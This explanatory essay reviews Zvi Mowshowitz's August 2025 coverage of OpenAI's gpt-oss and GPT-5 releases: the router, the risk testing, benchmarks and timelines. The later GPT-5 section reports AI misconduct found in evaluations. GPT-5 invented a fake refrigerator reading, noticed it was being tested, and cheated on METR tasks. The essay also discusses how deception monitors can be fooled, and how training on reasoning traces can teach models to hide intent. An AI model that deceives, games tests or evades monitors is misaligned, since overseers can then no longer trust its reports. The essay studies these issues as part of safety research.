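# Zvi Mowshowitz's August 2025 posts on gpt-oss, GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

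## What did OpenAI release in August 2025, and how did Mowshowitz cover it?

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and write replies to users. The models have open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them, and OpenAI cannot recall them. On 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5, another family of large language models, in its chatbot, ChatGPT, and withdrew the older models there, including the widely used GPT-4o. In response to strong protests from users, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

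Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer and former professional Magic: The Gathering player, covered these events on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. In an interview transcript posted online by JD-P (2023), he says he spends as much time as he can reading about the world and trying to understand it. He published five posts in the seven days after the GPT-5 launch, three of them about GPT-5 alone.

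In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz separates "mundane utility", the everyday good that people get out of AI, from underlying capability. He wants more mundane utility. In his view, advances in capability provide it, but they also bring closer an AI that could take control from humanity or kill everyone. The milestone people argue about is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", in a definition that Fortune (2025) quoted on launch day. Mowshowitz would like the cancer cures that such systems might bring, but he thinks nobody is ready to build the systems safely yet. So on the afternoon of the launch, he saw a GPT-5 that was more useful than its predecessors, but not much smarter, as about the best result he could have hoped for.

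### Two kinds of post

Mowshowitz publishes a numbered roundup, "AI #N", every Thursday, sorting the week's news under headings that mostly stay the same. Practical uses of AI go under "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility", failures under "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility", jobs under "They Took Our Jobs", semiconductors under "Chip City", and research on controlling AI under "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult". *AI #129* (2025) has 28 headings, each with a one-line summary in the contents list. In *AI #156 Part 2*, Mowshowitz reminded readers that bold type in that list marks his top picks and italics mark what he thinks most people can skip. Under each heading he mostly quotes other people's social media posts, often at length, and responds to them.

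Mowshowitz devotes one or more posts to a big release. He begins with the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests, then moves on to benchmark scores and other people's reactions, and ends with a verdict and advice on when to use the model. He covered GPT-5 in three posts on three consecutive days.

The reactions collected in *GPT-5s Are Alive* need careful interpretation. Mowshowitz says he orders them roughly from positive to negative and tries to keep the proportions of the original sample, though this time he had to cut more than usual. The sample leans heavily on people who post about AI on X, many of them programmers or researchers. He added a batch from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, where the mood was very different. He also pointed out a problem peculiar to this release: people said "GPT-5" without saying which of its models they had used, and OpenAI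 was changing the product while they were posting.

### The August posts

The posts came out in this order:

- **7 August:** AI #128, which he wrote about four hours before the GPT-5 launch. He put off gpt-oss to the next day.
- **8 August:** "OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News".
- **11 August:** "GPT-5s Are Alive: Basic Facts, Benchmarks and the Model Card".
- **12 August:** "GPT-5s Are Alive: Outside Reactions, the Router and the Resurrection of GPT-4o".
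- **13 August:** "GPT-5s Are Alive: Synthesis", with his verdict.
- **14 August:** "AI #129: Comically Unconstitutional".
- **The week of 18 August:** "GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment", on his worry that the messy launch had persuaded Washington that GPT-5 was a disaster, and AI #130 on the 21st.
- **The last week of August:** AI #131, in two parts. The second has the title "Various Misaligned Things".

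GPT-5 was only one of the subjects in the roundups. The title of *AI #129* refers to the US government's agreement to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China in return for 15% of the gross receipts. Mowshowitz thought the deal sold out national security, and he quoted the clause of the Constitution that forbids taxes on exports. A week later he reported that China was telling its companies not to buy the chips, and concluded that both governments were sabotaging themselves. That roundup also discussed a 200-page Meta document on what the company's AI companions may say to users, which he covered in a separate post as well. In *AI #131 Part 2*, he condemned the government's acquisition of a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel as extortion. He was equally critical of a new network of political action committees, backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman among others, with more than $100 million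 to spend against strict AI regulation.

### Several models under one name

OpenAI promoted GPT-5 as a way to simplify its menu of models, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). The old menu mixed fast models such as GPT-4o with reasoning models such as o3, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models do better on hard problems but are slower and cost more to run.

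GPT-5 in ChatGPT combined a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chose which of them answered each message. According to the system card, which Willison (2025) quotes in *GPT-5*, the router based its choice on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, whether it needed tools such as web search, and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this". Once a user hit a usage limit, smaller "mini" versions took over. The router also learned from how people used ChatGPT, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. OpenAI planned to merge everything into one model later.

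The names in the system card differed from the names in ChatGPT, and Mowshowitz added some of his own:

| Name in ChatGPT | Name in the system card | Predecessor | How a user got it in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Mowshowitz also writes GPT-5-Fast) | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | Through the router, for most questions |
| GPT-5-Thinking | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Through the router, or by hand on a paid plan |
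| GPT-5-Thinking-Mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | After reaching a limit; on the paid menu by 13 August |
| GPT-5-Pro | gpt-5-thinking-pro | o3 Pro | By hand, on the $200-a-month Pro plan |

He calls the whole routed product GPT-5-Auto. Programmers who used GPT-5 through OpenAI's developer interface had no router and instead chose from three model sizes and four levels of reasoning effort.

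Mowshowitz thought GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-Pro clearly improved on o3 and o3 Pro, chiefly because they hallucinated less (presented fewer false statements as fact). He thought the fast model was hardly better than GPT-4o, apart from a change of personality and somewhat less sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. These differences matter when reading that month's opinions of GPT-5, because someone who judged it by typing one question into ChatGPT could have been using either the fast model or GPT-5-Thinking. OpenAI later set 13 February 2026 as the date for removing GPT-5's fast and reasoning models from ChatGPT, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026).

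### What went wrong at the launch

Altman admitted on 8 August that GPT-5's router, the "autoswitcher", had been down for a good part of its first day, which made the model seem "way dumber". He said OpenAI was also adjusting how hard a question had to be before the router sent it to the reasoning model. Some of the harshest early reviews therefore describe GPT-5 with a broken router, but Mowshowitz also quotes a user who had switched to GPT-5-Thinking manually and still hated it.

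Subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan also objected to their initial limit of 200 messages a week to GPT-5-Thinking, which many took for a permanent cut. OpenAI doubled the limit when the rollout was complete and then raised it to 3,000, with GPT-5-Thinking-Mini as a fallback after that. Mowshowitz criticized the company for not telling people the low limit was temporary, but he thought 3,000 was plenty, far more than he had ever used in a week, and dropped the subject.

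The launch presentation also had flaws. One viewer worked out that GPT-5's figure on a slide about deceptive behaviour should have been about 17. Right after the presenters described the drop in hallucinations, their example repeated a well-known mistake about how wings produce lift. In a demonstration game, the player could keep jumping in mid-air forever.

Mowshowitz compared these mistakes to a venue leaving brown M&Ms backstage for the rock band Van Halen, whose contract banned them. A venue that missed that clause had probably missed others, including ones about safety. He wrote that such mistakes did not bode well for the day when OpenAI has to manage the release of AGI, although he thought one commentator was overreacting when she raised her estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 10 to 15 points over the charts. The comparison is weak for the slides, whose errors a proofreader could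 have caught. It fits the router better, because OpenAI had built the whole product around the router and it broke within hours.

### The dispute over the router

Even people unimpressed by GPT-5 tended to find the router interesting. In his 17 August newsletter, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) called it the most significant part of the release.

Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who had early access to GPT-5, made the case for it in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. Reasoning takes time and money, so OpenAI had made a fast model the default and left the better ones in a menu. Many people had never seen what AI could do because they never opened the menu or could not make sense of the names in it. To someone who did not follow the subject, 4o looked like a higher number than o3. In *Mass Intelligence*, Mollick (2025) later cited OpenAI's figure that fewer than 7% of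 paying customers regularly chose o3.

Mowshowitz agreed with most of that. He counted it as a real gain that someone who had only used GPT-4o would now get a reasoning model when the question called for one. But in the first of the three GPT-5 posts, he objected that the router would probably pick smaller models too often, because OpenAI saves computing power each time it does. A user who gets a bad answer also can't know what to do about it, because adding "think hard" might fix an answer from the fast model, but if the reasoning model wrote it, the question may be beyond GPT-5.

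OpenAI soon addressed part of this. On 8 August it promised to show more clearly which model had answered, as 9to5Mac (2025) reported, and the next day users could find out by hovering over a menu beneath the reply. The menu helps with diagnosis if users know it is there, but it doesn't address the incentive.

Mollick provided the best evidence of how the router behaved. He asked GPT-5 to draw an otter using a laptop on a plane by writing code for the shapes, which is hard because the model cannot see what it is drawing. About two times in three, the router classified the task as easy and GPT-5 instantly returned a poor picture. Otherwise, the reasoning model spent six or seven seconds on it and drew a much better one. When he chose GPT-5-Thinking and encouraged it to think hard, it took around 30 seconds and added steam to the coffee. This is one prompt from one user, but it shows that the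 router could handle the same request differently by chance. By 9 August, Mollick was complaining that people who did not pay to choose a model sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, even within a single conversation. Willison (2025) recorded the complaint and the independent index Mollick pointed to, which ranked GPT-5 first at its highest reasoning setting but below GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, at its lowest.

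Mowshowitz argued that the router had made matters worse for heavy users. He used to be able to leave o3 selected. GPT-5-Thinking was slow even on easy questions, because OpenAI relied on the router to decide when a quick answer would do, so he now had to choose again with every message. The router also never sent anyone to Deep Research or Agent Mode, ChatGPT's tools for long investigations and for carrying out tasks online, or to a competitor's model that might do the job better. He was less sure what ordinary users should see. Ben Thompson, a business analyst, wanted OpenAI to hide the choice and cater to people who don't care about it. Mowshowitz conceded that this might be right as a default, provided the other options stayed available in the settings.

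Altman soon reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Mowshowitz was amazed that the earlier Plus figure had been so low, since these users were paying for the better models. The figures support Mollick's account of the old menu. It is harder to say how much of the rise the router caused, at least for Plus subscribers, who could also select GPT-5-Thinking by hand and were hearing widespread advice to do so. The figures also count people rather than messages, so they don't show whether the hard questions were the ones that reached the reasoning model.

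Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, told Goldman that perfecting a router could be as hard as building Amazon's recommendation system, which took years. He still expected routing to last, partly because it saves money.

For most ChatGPT users, the router lasted four months. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that on 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Their messages then went by default to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in the newer series. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions and argued that OpenAI should have taught them why a slower answer is often better.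 If Gizmodo is right that cost was the reason, Mowshowitz correctly identified the pressure on OpenAI but expected it to have a different effect. The router had been giving free users the expensive model more often than before, so OpenAI saved money by removing the router.

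## Was OpenAI right to release gpt-oss?

OpenAI can never withdraw gpt-oss, so the decision to release it mattered more than the fault in GPT-5's router, which OpenAI could repair within a day. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, published the day after GPT-5 launched, Mowshowitz praised how OpenAI had tested the models for danger but called the release a huge mistake, mainly because he thought it would help Chinese AI companies catch up.

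### Two small, cheap models

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for gpt-oss-120b and 20.9 billion for gpt-oss-20b. Both are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a small part of the network for each token (a word or a piece of one). Each layer of the larger model has 128 experts and uses four of them per token, so about 5.1 billion parameters are active at a time. The smaller model uses 3.6 billion. R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token.

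OpenAI also compressed most of the parameters to 4.25 bits each. At that size, the larger model's 120 billion parameters take up 510 billion bits, or about 64 gigabytes, so the model fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. At 16 bits each, a common format, they would need about 240 gigabytes. The actual file is about 65 gigabytes because OpenAI left some parameters uncompressed. The smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

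Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million at a rental price of $2 to $4 an hour. The smaller one cost a little over a tenth as much. These figures exclude salaries, data and failed experiments, and Mowshowitz thought the main expense was collecting the data and working out how to train on it.

Anyone may use, modify and sell the models under the Apache 2.0 licence. Altman said they performed comparably to o4-mini, OpenAI's small closed reasoning model at the time. In the model card, OpenAI claimed only that gpt-oss-120b "approaches" o4-mini. Mowshowitz had hoped for something small enough to run on an ordinary phone, which would have been useful and less risky, but he was glad that OpenAI went no larger.

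### The test for dangerous uses

Developers of open models had usually measured how often the released version refused dangerous requests, but that tells you little about a model that anyone can retrain. OpenAI therefore used adversarial fine-tuning, training gpt-oss-120b further to make it as dangerous as a capable attacker could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on the work, assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but unable to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI made a version that no longer refused dangerous requests, then trained it for biology and, separately, for cybersecurity.

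OpenAI concluded that the results did not reach "High", a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss did not go well beyond the open models people could already download.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, on only one test, by one point, and scored lower on the rest. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models did about equally well. The cybersecurity training barely helped, and no model, including o3, could break into any of the simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of those failures to general faults, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up too early. This is limited reassurance,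 because developers work hard to remove these faults from each new model.

Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. One reviewer was METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR (2025) later stressed that it had examined the method but had not judged whether OpenAI should release the weights.

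Mowshowitz thought this was the right way to test an open model, provided that a bad result would really have stopped the release. He contrasted OpenAI with Meta and DeepSeek, which in his view release open models without visibly asking how an attacker could modify them. He also wanted adversarial fine-tuning to become standard for closed models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, gave the company credit too. But he complained that OpenAI had once committed to testing all its frontier models this rigorously, which would have included GPT-5, and had then broken the commitment and quietly deleted it.

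Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he still saw about a 25% chance that people would look back on gpt-oss-120b as a High-risk model, but thought releasing it would make the world safer on balance. His estimate is a useful corrective to OpenAI's flat "no" on whether the model was High-risk, because a 25% chance is large when the release can't be undone.

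### How one release justifies the next

Mowshowitz was less convinced that gpt-oss added little to what other open models could do in biology. He thought one of OpenAI's charts showed "a potentially substantial jump", though he saw smaller jumps elsewhere. He also pointed out that gpt-oss was far cheaper and faster to run than Kimi K2, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters, but he wasn't sure this would matter to an attacker.

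OpenAI's paper partly supports his doubt. On a new test of finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin, even before the extra training. But much of the comparison was unequal, because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model and trained it to browse the web but did neither for the Chinese models. It therefore underestimated what an attacker could get out of them, and part of the jump Mowshowitz saw might disappear in an equal comparison.

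His objection to the rule itself is harder to answer. If a developer may release any model that is not much more dangerous than the existing ones, each release raises the baseline for the next. He wrote that OpenAI had made "a smaller, cheaper and more effective model" and released it because it was only somewhat more effective, and that the process could now repeat.

The baseline for judging gpt-oss changed while OpenAI was testing it. At first the company compared gpt-oss mainly with an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then two Chinese companies released stronger open models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI added both to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. It might have concluded otherwise if the same model had been ready a few months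 earlier.

Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of open releases could raise the frontier to High or beyond in small steps, and said developers should therefore consider absolute risk too. OpenAI's High threshold is a limit on absolute risk, but it applies only to OpenAI. Mowshowitz conceded that if Meta and the Chinese labs were going to release their models regardless, OpenAI's small step made little difference.

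### The case against helping rivals

Mowshowitz saw distillation as the main practical downside of the release. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. OpenAI's model card does not discuss this risk.

He noted that gpt-oss shows its full chain of reasoning, which OpenAI hides in its closed models, so a rival can cheaply generate millions of reasoning traces and train its own model on them. Chinese labs could also build on the weights, which the licence allows, and work out some of OpenAI's training methods. He expected them to do all of this within months, narrowing the gap between Chinese and American models. Commentators would then cite this as proof that American export controls on AI chips had failed, even though an American company had helped narrow the gap.

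Mowshowitz also worried that others might reward or punish the content of gpt-oss's reasoning traces in training, which he calls "The Most Forbidden Technique". OpenAI had avoided doing this because a model under that pressure can learn to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. Anyone who builds on gpt-oss is free to do it, and might be tempted to if it raised benchmark scores.

Some of his support for the forecast was poor. He quoted an answer from OpenAI's o3-Pro, which estimated that gpt-oss would bring forward Chinese parity with "GPT-4-class" models by six to nine months. But Chinese labs had passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, well before August 2025. The argument also depends on Chinese labs learning more from gpt-oss than from the models they already had, and R1's full reasoning had been visible since January.

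The best counterargument, Mowshowitz wrote, was that nobody would want to use the models if they weren't good enough. He feared they would be strong enough in a few areas to be worth distilling but too weak elsewhere for much practical use. America would then face the downsides of the release and get little benefit from it.

Altman expected the release to do far more good than harm. He argued that people should be able to control and modify their own AI, that running a model at home protects privacy, and that open models would lead to new research and products. He also wanted the world to build on open AI from the United States, "based on democratic values". Competition clearly played a part too. After DeepSeek's success in January, Altman had said OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Fortune, 2025). Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had given in to pressure. Altman's arguments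 about privacy and control hold even if few people use the model, but his argument about building on American AI depends on wide adoption.

### How good were the models?

The science and mathematics scores of gpt-oss-120b were excellent for August 2025. Without tools, it correctly answered 80.1% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and 92.5% of those in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

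gpt-oss was weaker on general knowledge. One user quoted by Mowshowitz called the model "unbelievably ignorant" and cited a score of 6.7% on SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions. That was the score of the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. The larger one got 16.8% and o4-mini got 23.4%, all without web access. Both gpt-oss models also tended to guess. The smaller gave wrong answers to 91.4% of the questions and the larger to 78.2%. OpenAI said that it expected this of small models and that looking things up reduces the errors. Several users suspected that OpenAI had trained the models mostly on text written by other models, perhaps to avoid copyright trouble.

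First impressions also depended on which company was running the model. Håvard Ihle, who maintains WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, got 35.5% from gpt-oss-120b when he let the service OpenRouter choose the host, and 40.2% when he chose the host Fireworks. The 20b model scored 35.9% on Fireworks, so a poor host could cancel out the advantage of a model more than five times the size. Some disappointed users may have been judging a badly configured copy.

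Others were impressed, including one programmer who found gpt-oss-120b clearly smarter than R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 in his own tests. Another user ranked it below much smaller Qwen models. Mowshowitz thought the models were good at the kinds of reasoning OpenAI had aimed for, but guessed that people would find few worthwhile uses for them. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, a review of the field at the end of 2025, placed gpt-oss-120b slightly behind MiniMax M2, then the leading Chinese open model. However, that ranking is based on an index of benchmarks, and gpt-oss looked best on benchmarks.

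### What happened next

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 68.3 million downloads of gpt-oss-20b and 37.8 million of gpt-oss-120b by May 2026 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Each came first in its size class, and the larger model had six times as many downloads as the runner-up. Downloads are a noisy measure, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, while a company that serves millions of people may download a model once. Still, the lead is too large to fit the prediction that nobody would want these models.

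The release of gpt-oss did not make American models the world's default. According to Lambert and Brand, total downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American models in late July 2025, just before gpt-oss came out, and by March 2026 China led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of key open-weights models, drawn up for a Harvard lecture in October, in which gpt-oss is the only American entry from 2025 or 2026.

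There is also evidence that gpt-oss has been distilled, though not by the labs Mowshowitz had in mind. In *Learning to Reason*, Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025), from the Israeli research centre DICTA and Nvidia, compared gpt-oss-120b with R1 as a teacher. They collected both models' reasoning on 300,000 mathematics problems, kept the 242,000 that both had solved, and trained two 12-billion-parameter models on each set of traces. Accuracy was about the same with either teacher. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, one student model solved 25 with either teacher, and the other solved nine after learning from gpt-oss and seven after learning from R1. But the models trained on gpt-oss's traces needed about a quarter as many tokens per answer, which makes them much cheaper to run.

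So Mowshowitz was right that others could distil gpt-oss, and DICTA said it would publish the traces for anyone to use. In this experiment, however, gpt-oss added brevity, and a Chinese model was already an equally good teacher of accuracy. Hobbyists have also distilled gpt-oss, in one case into a small Qwen model listed in Featherless' *gpt-oss-120b-Distill-Qwen3-4B-Thinking* (2025). No leading Chinese lab appears to have reported doing so, but a lab might well not disclose it.

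Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models by looking up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. R1 trailed by 130 days when it came out, which suggests that the Chinese labs have narrowed the gap, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by only 71 days in July 2024.

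Other measurements show a wider gap or no narrowing. The research group Epoch AI once estimated the average lag at three months, and later estimated it at four for the period since January 2026. Barry puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, seven months before gpt-oss was released.

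A narrow gap does not show that gpt-oss caused it. Chinese labs were already only months behind when OpenAI released the models, and any of their own research, better access to chips or distillation from closed models could have kept them there. The makers of Kimi K3.1 Pro also have little left to learn from a model that roughly matched o4-mini in August 2025. The last step of the forecast is just as hard to attribute to gpt-oss. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert complained that the simple story of China inevitably catching up spreads more easily than the complicated truth, but he did not trace that story to OpenAI's release.

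The gap matters more for Mowshowitz's objection to the relative threshold. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent model as High risk in biology in July 2025. More than ten months, the longest lag in these studies, have passed since then, so the best open models have probably overtaken ChatGPT Agent in general ability. General scores do not measure skill in biology directly, however. Chinese labs would probably have reached that point without gpt-oss, but a developer that applied only OpenAI's relative test today would be comparing its new model with those labs' models.

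## How good was GPT-5, and did it show that AI progress was slowing?

Many people treated GPT-5, unlike gpt-oss, as a measure of how fast AI was improving. Mowshowitz called GPT-5 "a good, but not great, model" and thought most of these people were reading too much into it.

### Fewer false statements

Mowshowitz preferred GPT-5-Thinking to o3 mainly because it hallucinated less. o3 was good at hard problems but made things up so often that he called it "the Lying Liar". In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5-Thinking made slightly fewer true claims than o3 and far fewer false ones.

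The gain mostly disappeared on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions on which gpt-oss did badly. Mowshowitz doubted the test because its results showed o3 hallucinating less than GPT-4o. A simpler explanation is that SimpleQA mostly measures factual recall, while OpenAI had focused on reducing reasoning errors on complex, open-ended questions.

He was less consistent about GPT-5-Pro. In his summary he calls it a substantial upgrade on o3-Pro, but later in the same post he describes the consensus as "better, but not a ton better". OpenAI had removed o3-Pro from the menu by then, so users could no longer compare the two. The company reported that outside experts preferred GPT-5-Pro to GPT-5-Thinking 67.8% of the time on more than 1,000 practical questions, and that GPT-5-Pro made 22% fewer major errors.

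Mowshowitz had a low opinion of the fast model, and one user he quoted rated it equal to or slightly worse than GPT-4o. But another, Nabeel Qureshi, thought the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was the biggest upgrade of all for a typical user.

Mowshowitz listed better writing as the other big gain, though only with GPT-5-Thinking. He had little to compare it with, since he almost never asks a language model to write for him. The forecaster Peter Wildeford had the opposite impression, saying in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* (2025) that the writing got worse when the model thought for longer.

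Other people's verdicts varied with what they used GPT-5 for. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had early access, found it much better than o3 on economics, history and ideas, and called it the best learning tool he had. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the belief that scaling up language models will produce AGI, called it "late, overhyped & underwhelming". Mowshowitz also quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who saw at most a slight improvement in mathematics. In one test GPT-5-Pro cited a paper that did not exist, though Litt found its web search much better.

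Programmers were split too. An OpenAI researcher had said GPT-5 was "way better" at software engineering than Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best model at the time. In Epoch AI's early results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Opus scored 63% and GPT-5, on its medium reasoning setting, scored 59%. Mowshowitz thought either was a plausible choice, but he was relying on other people because he had been too busy to write any code since before Opus 4 came out.

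Mowshowitz had been using mainly Claude Opus, but he moved a substantial share of his questions to ChatGPT because he found GPT-5-Thinking much more reliable than o3. He still planned to ask both Claude and ChatGPT about anything important.

### Did GPT-5 deceive people less?

OpenAI used an automated monitor to look for deception in the models' chains of reasoning. The monitor flagged 2.1% of GPT-5-Thinking's responses, against 4.8% of o3's. On a test set of deceptive and honest conversations, about 81% of the conversations it flagged were deceptive (its precision), and it caught about 84% of the deceptive ones. Mowshowitz did not much trust a rate as low as 2.1% from a monitor with 81% precision.

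A simple calculation, which is neither Mowshowitz's nor OpenAI's, shows roughly how much the monitor's errors matter. If its 81% precision and 84% recall both hold for the responses OpenAI measured, the true rate of deception is 2.1% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84, or about 2.0%, because the false alarms and missed cases almost cancel out. But precision is lower when deception is rarer, because false alarms then make up a larger share of the flags. If only the recall holds, the true rate could be anywhere from 0, if every flag was a false alarm, to 2.5%, if every flag was correct.

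So his distrust is reasonable, but a precision of 81% is no reason to think the true rate was much higher than 2.1%. It would be much higher only if the monitor missed more deception than it did on the test set. The improvement over o3 is more certain than either model's rate. If false alarms were equally common for both models, they cancel out, and GPT-5-Thinking's deception rate was about 3.2 percentage points lower.

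Mowshowitz's deeper objection was that OpenAI had got this result by something close to training on the test. The company had trained the model on impossible tasks, where the right answer was to admit it couldn't do them, and then found that it deceived less on tasks of that kind. The model might have learned to be honest in those situations while remaining just as likely to deceive in others.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, offered some evidence against this. In scenarios Apollo designed to provoke deception, GPT-5-Thinking took deceptive actions in about 4% of runs and o3 in about 8%. But *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* also describes one test on which o3 was almost always honest and GPT-5 did worse. Asked to report a refrigerator's temperature, GPT-5 invented a backup refrigerator and made up a reading for it. In 10–20%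 of Apollo's tests, GPT-5 also mentioned that it was being evaluated, and Apollo found weak evidence that this affected how often it schemed.

### METR's measurement

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%.

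GPT-5-Thinking's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, with a range of 1 to 4.5 hours. This doesn't mean that it worked alone for two hours, and its reliability varied from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed o3 at 1 hour 32 minutes and the previous record holder, xAI's Grok 4, at 1 hour 50 minutes.

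Mowshowitz suspected that fewer hallucinations explained much of this gain, perhaps all of it. If so, the improvement should have been biggest at high reliability. But the 80% time horizon rose by only a quarter over o3's, from 20 minutes to 25, while the 50% horizon rose by about half. Mowshowitz noticed that the 80% result was no better than the trend and called it curious. The estimates are imprecise, but they count against his explanation.

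METR concluded that GPT-5 posed little risk of catastrophe through speeding up AI research, copying itself out of human control or sabotaging its developers. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, these activities take weeks of work, so METR would not worry until a model had a time horizon of roughly 40 hours at 50% success or eight hours at 80%.

That reassurance depends on the model trying its best, but METR found that it sometimes recognised a test and changed its approach in response. It once named the exact test environment, though it guessed wrong in other runs. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), a review of the model's reasoning suggested that deliberate underperformance was unlikely but also found many cases of cheating. Mowshowitz accepted the conclusion for GPT-5, but he expected a more capable model to hide its abilities if it had something to gain.

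### What GPT-5 did to forecasts

Mowshowitz took GPT-5 as strong evidence against very fast progress and weak evidence for slower progress in general. Before August 2025, the next big release could have been a huge leap, showing that current methods could reach AGI within a year or two. GPT-5 was not, so anyone who had taken that possibility seriously had to consider it less likely. But GPT-5 was about as good as expected from the trend. Wildeford had forecast a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, and the actual figure was well within his range.

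The launch felt like a slowdown partly because people compared GPT-5 with the wrong model. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was large, but OpenAI had already delivered most of it with the reasoning models o1 and o3. Wildeford thought OpenAI should have called o1 "GPT-5".

Wildeford left his median date for AGI at 2033. One of his readers objected that a result on trend should move the median slightly later, because it removes some of the extreme possibilities. That is correct if the possibilities removed are the early ones. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2028 and a 50% chance of arriving before 2033. Halving the first probability and scaling up everything else reduces the second to about 44%. Mowshowitz's view that very short timelines became much less likely and the median moved somewhat later is therefore more consistent than Wildeford's.

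Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that GPT-5 should lengthen AGI timelines only if scaling up base models no longer helps much and AGI requires better ones. A base model is the network that a developer first trains on huge amounts of text, and Hobbhahn started from Epoch AI's argument that GPT-5 was not built on a larger one. OpenAI might have stopped scaling up because it no longer helped much, because the next step was taking longer to get right, or because customers didn't need a bigger model. AGI might require better base models, or it might need only more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever succeeds. Hobbhahn barely changed his own forecast, because his short timelines came mostly from reinforcement learning.

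That last step is weak because Hobbhahn used GPT-5 as evidence about base models, when it was also evidence about reinforcement learning. Wildeford thought GPT-5 ruled out very rapid gains from that method. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning could produce time horizons of eight hours by then. The actual figure was barely over two hours, and he now thought AGI before 2029 was substantially less likely.

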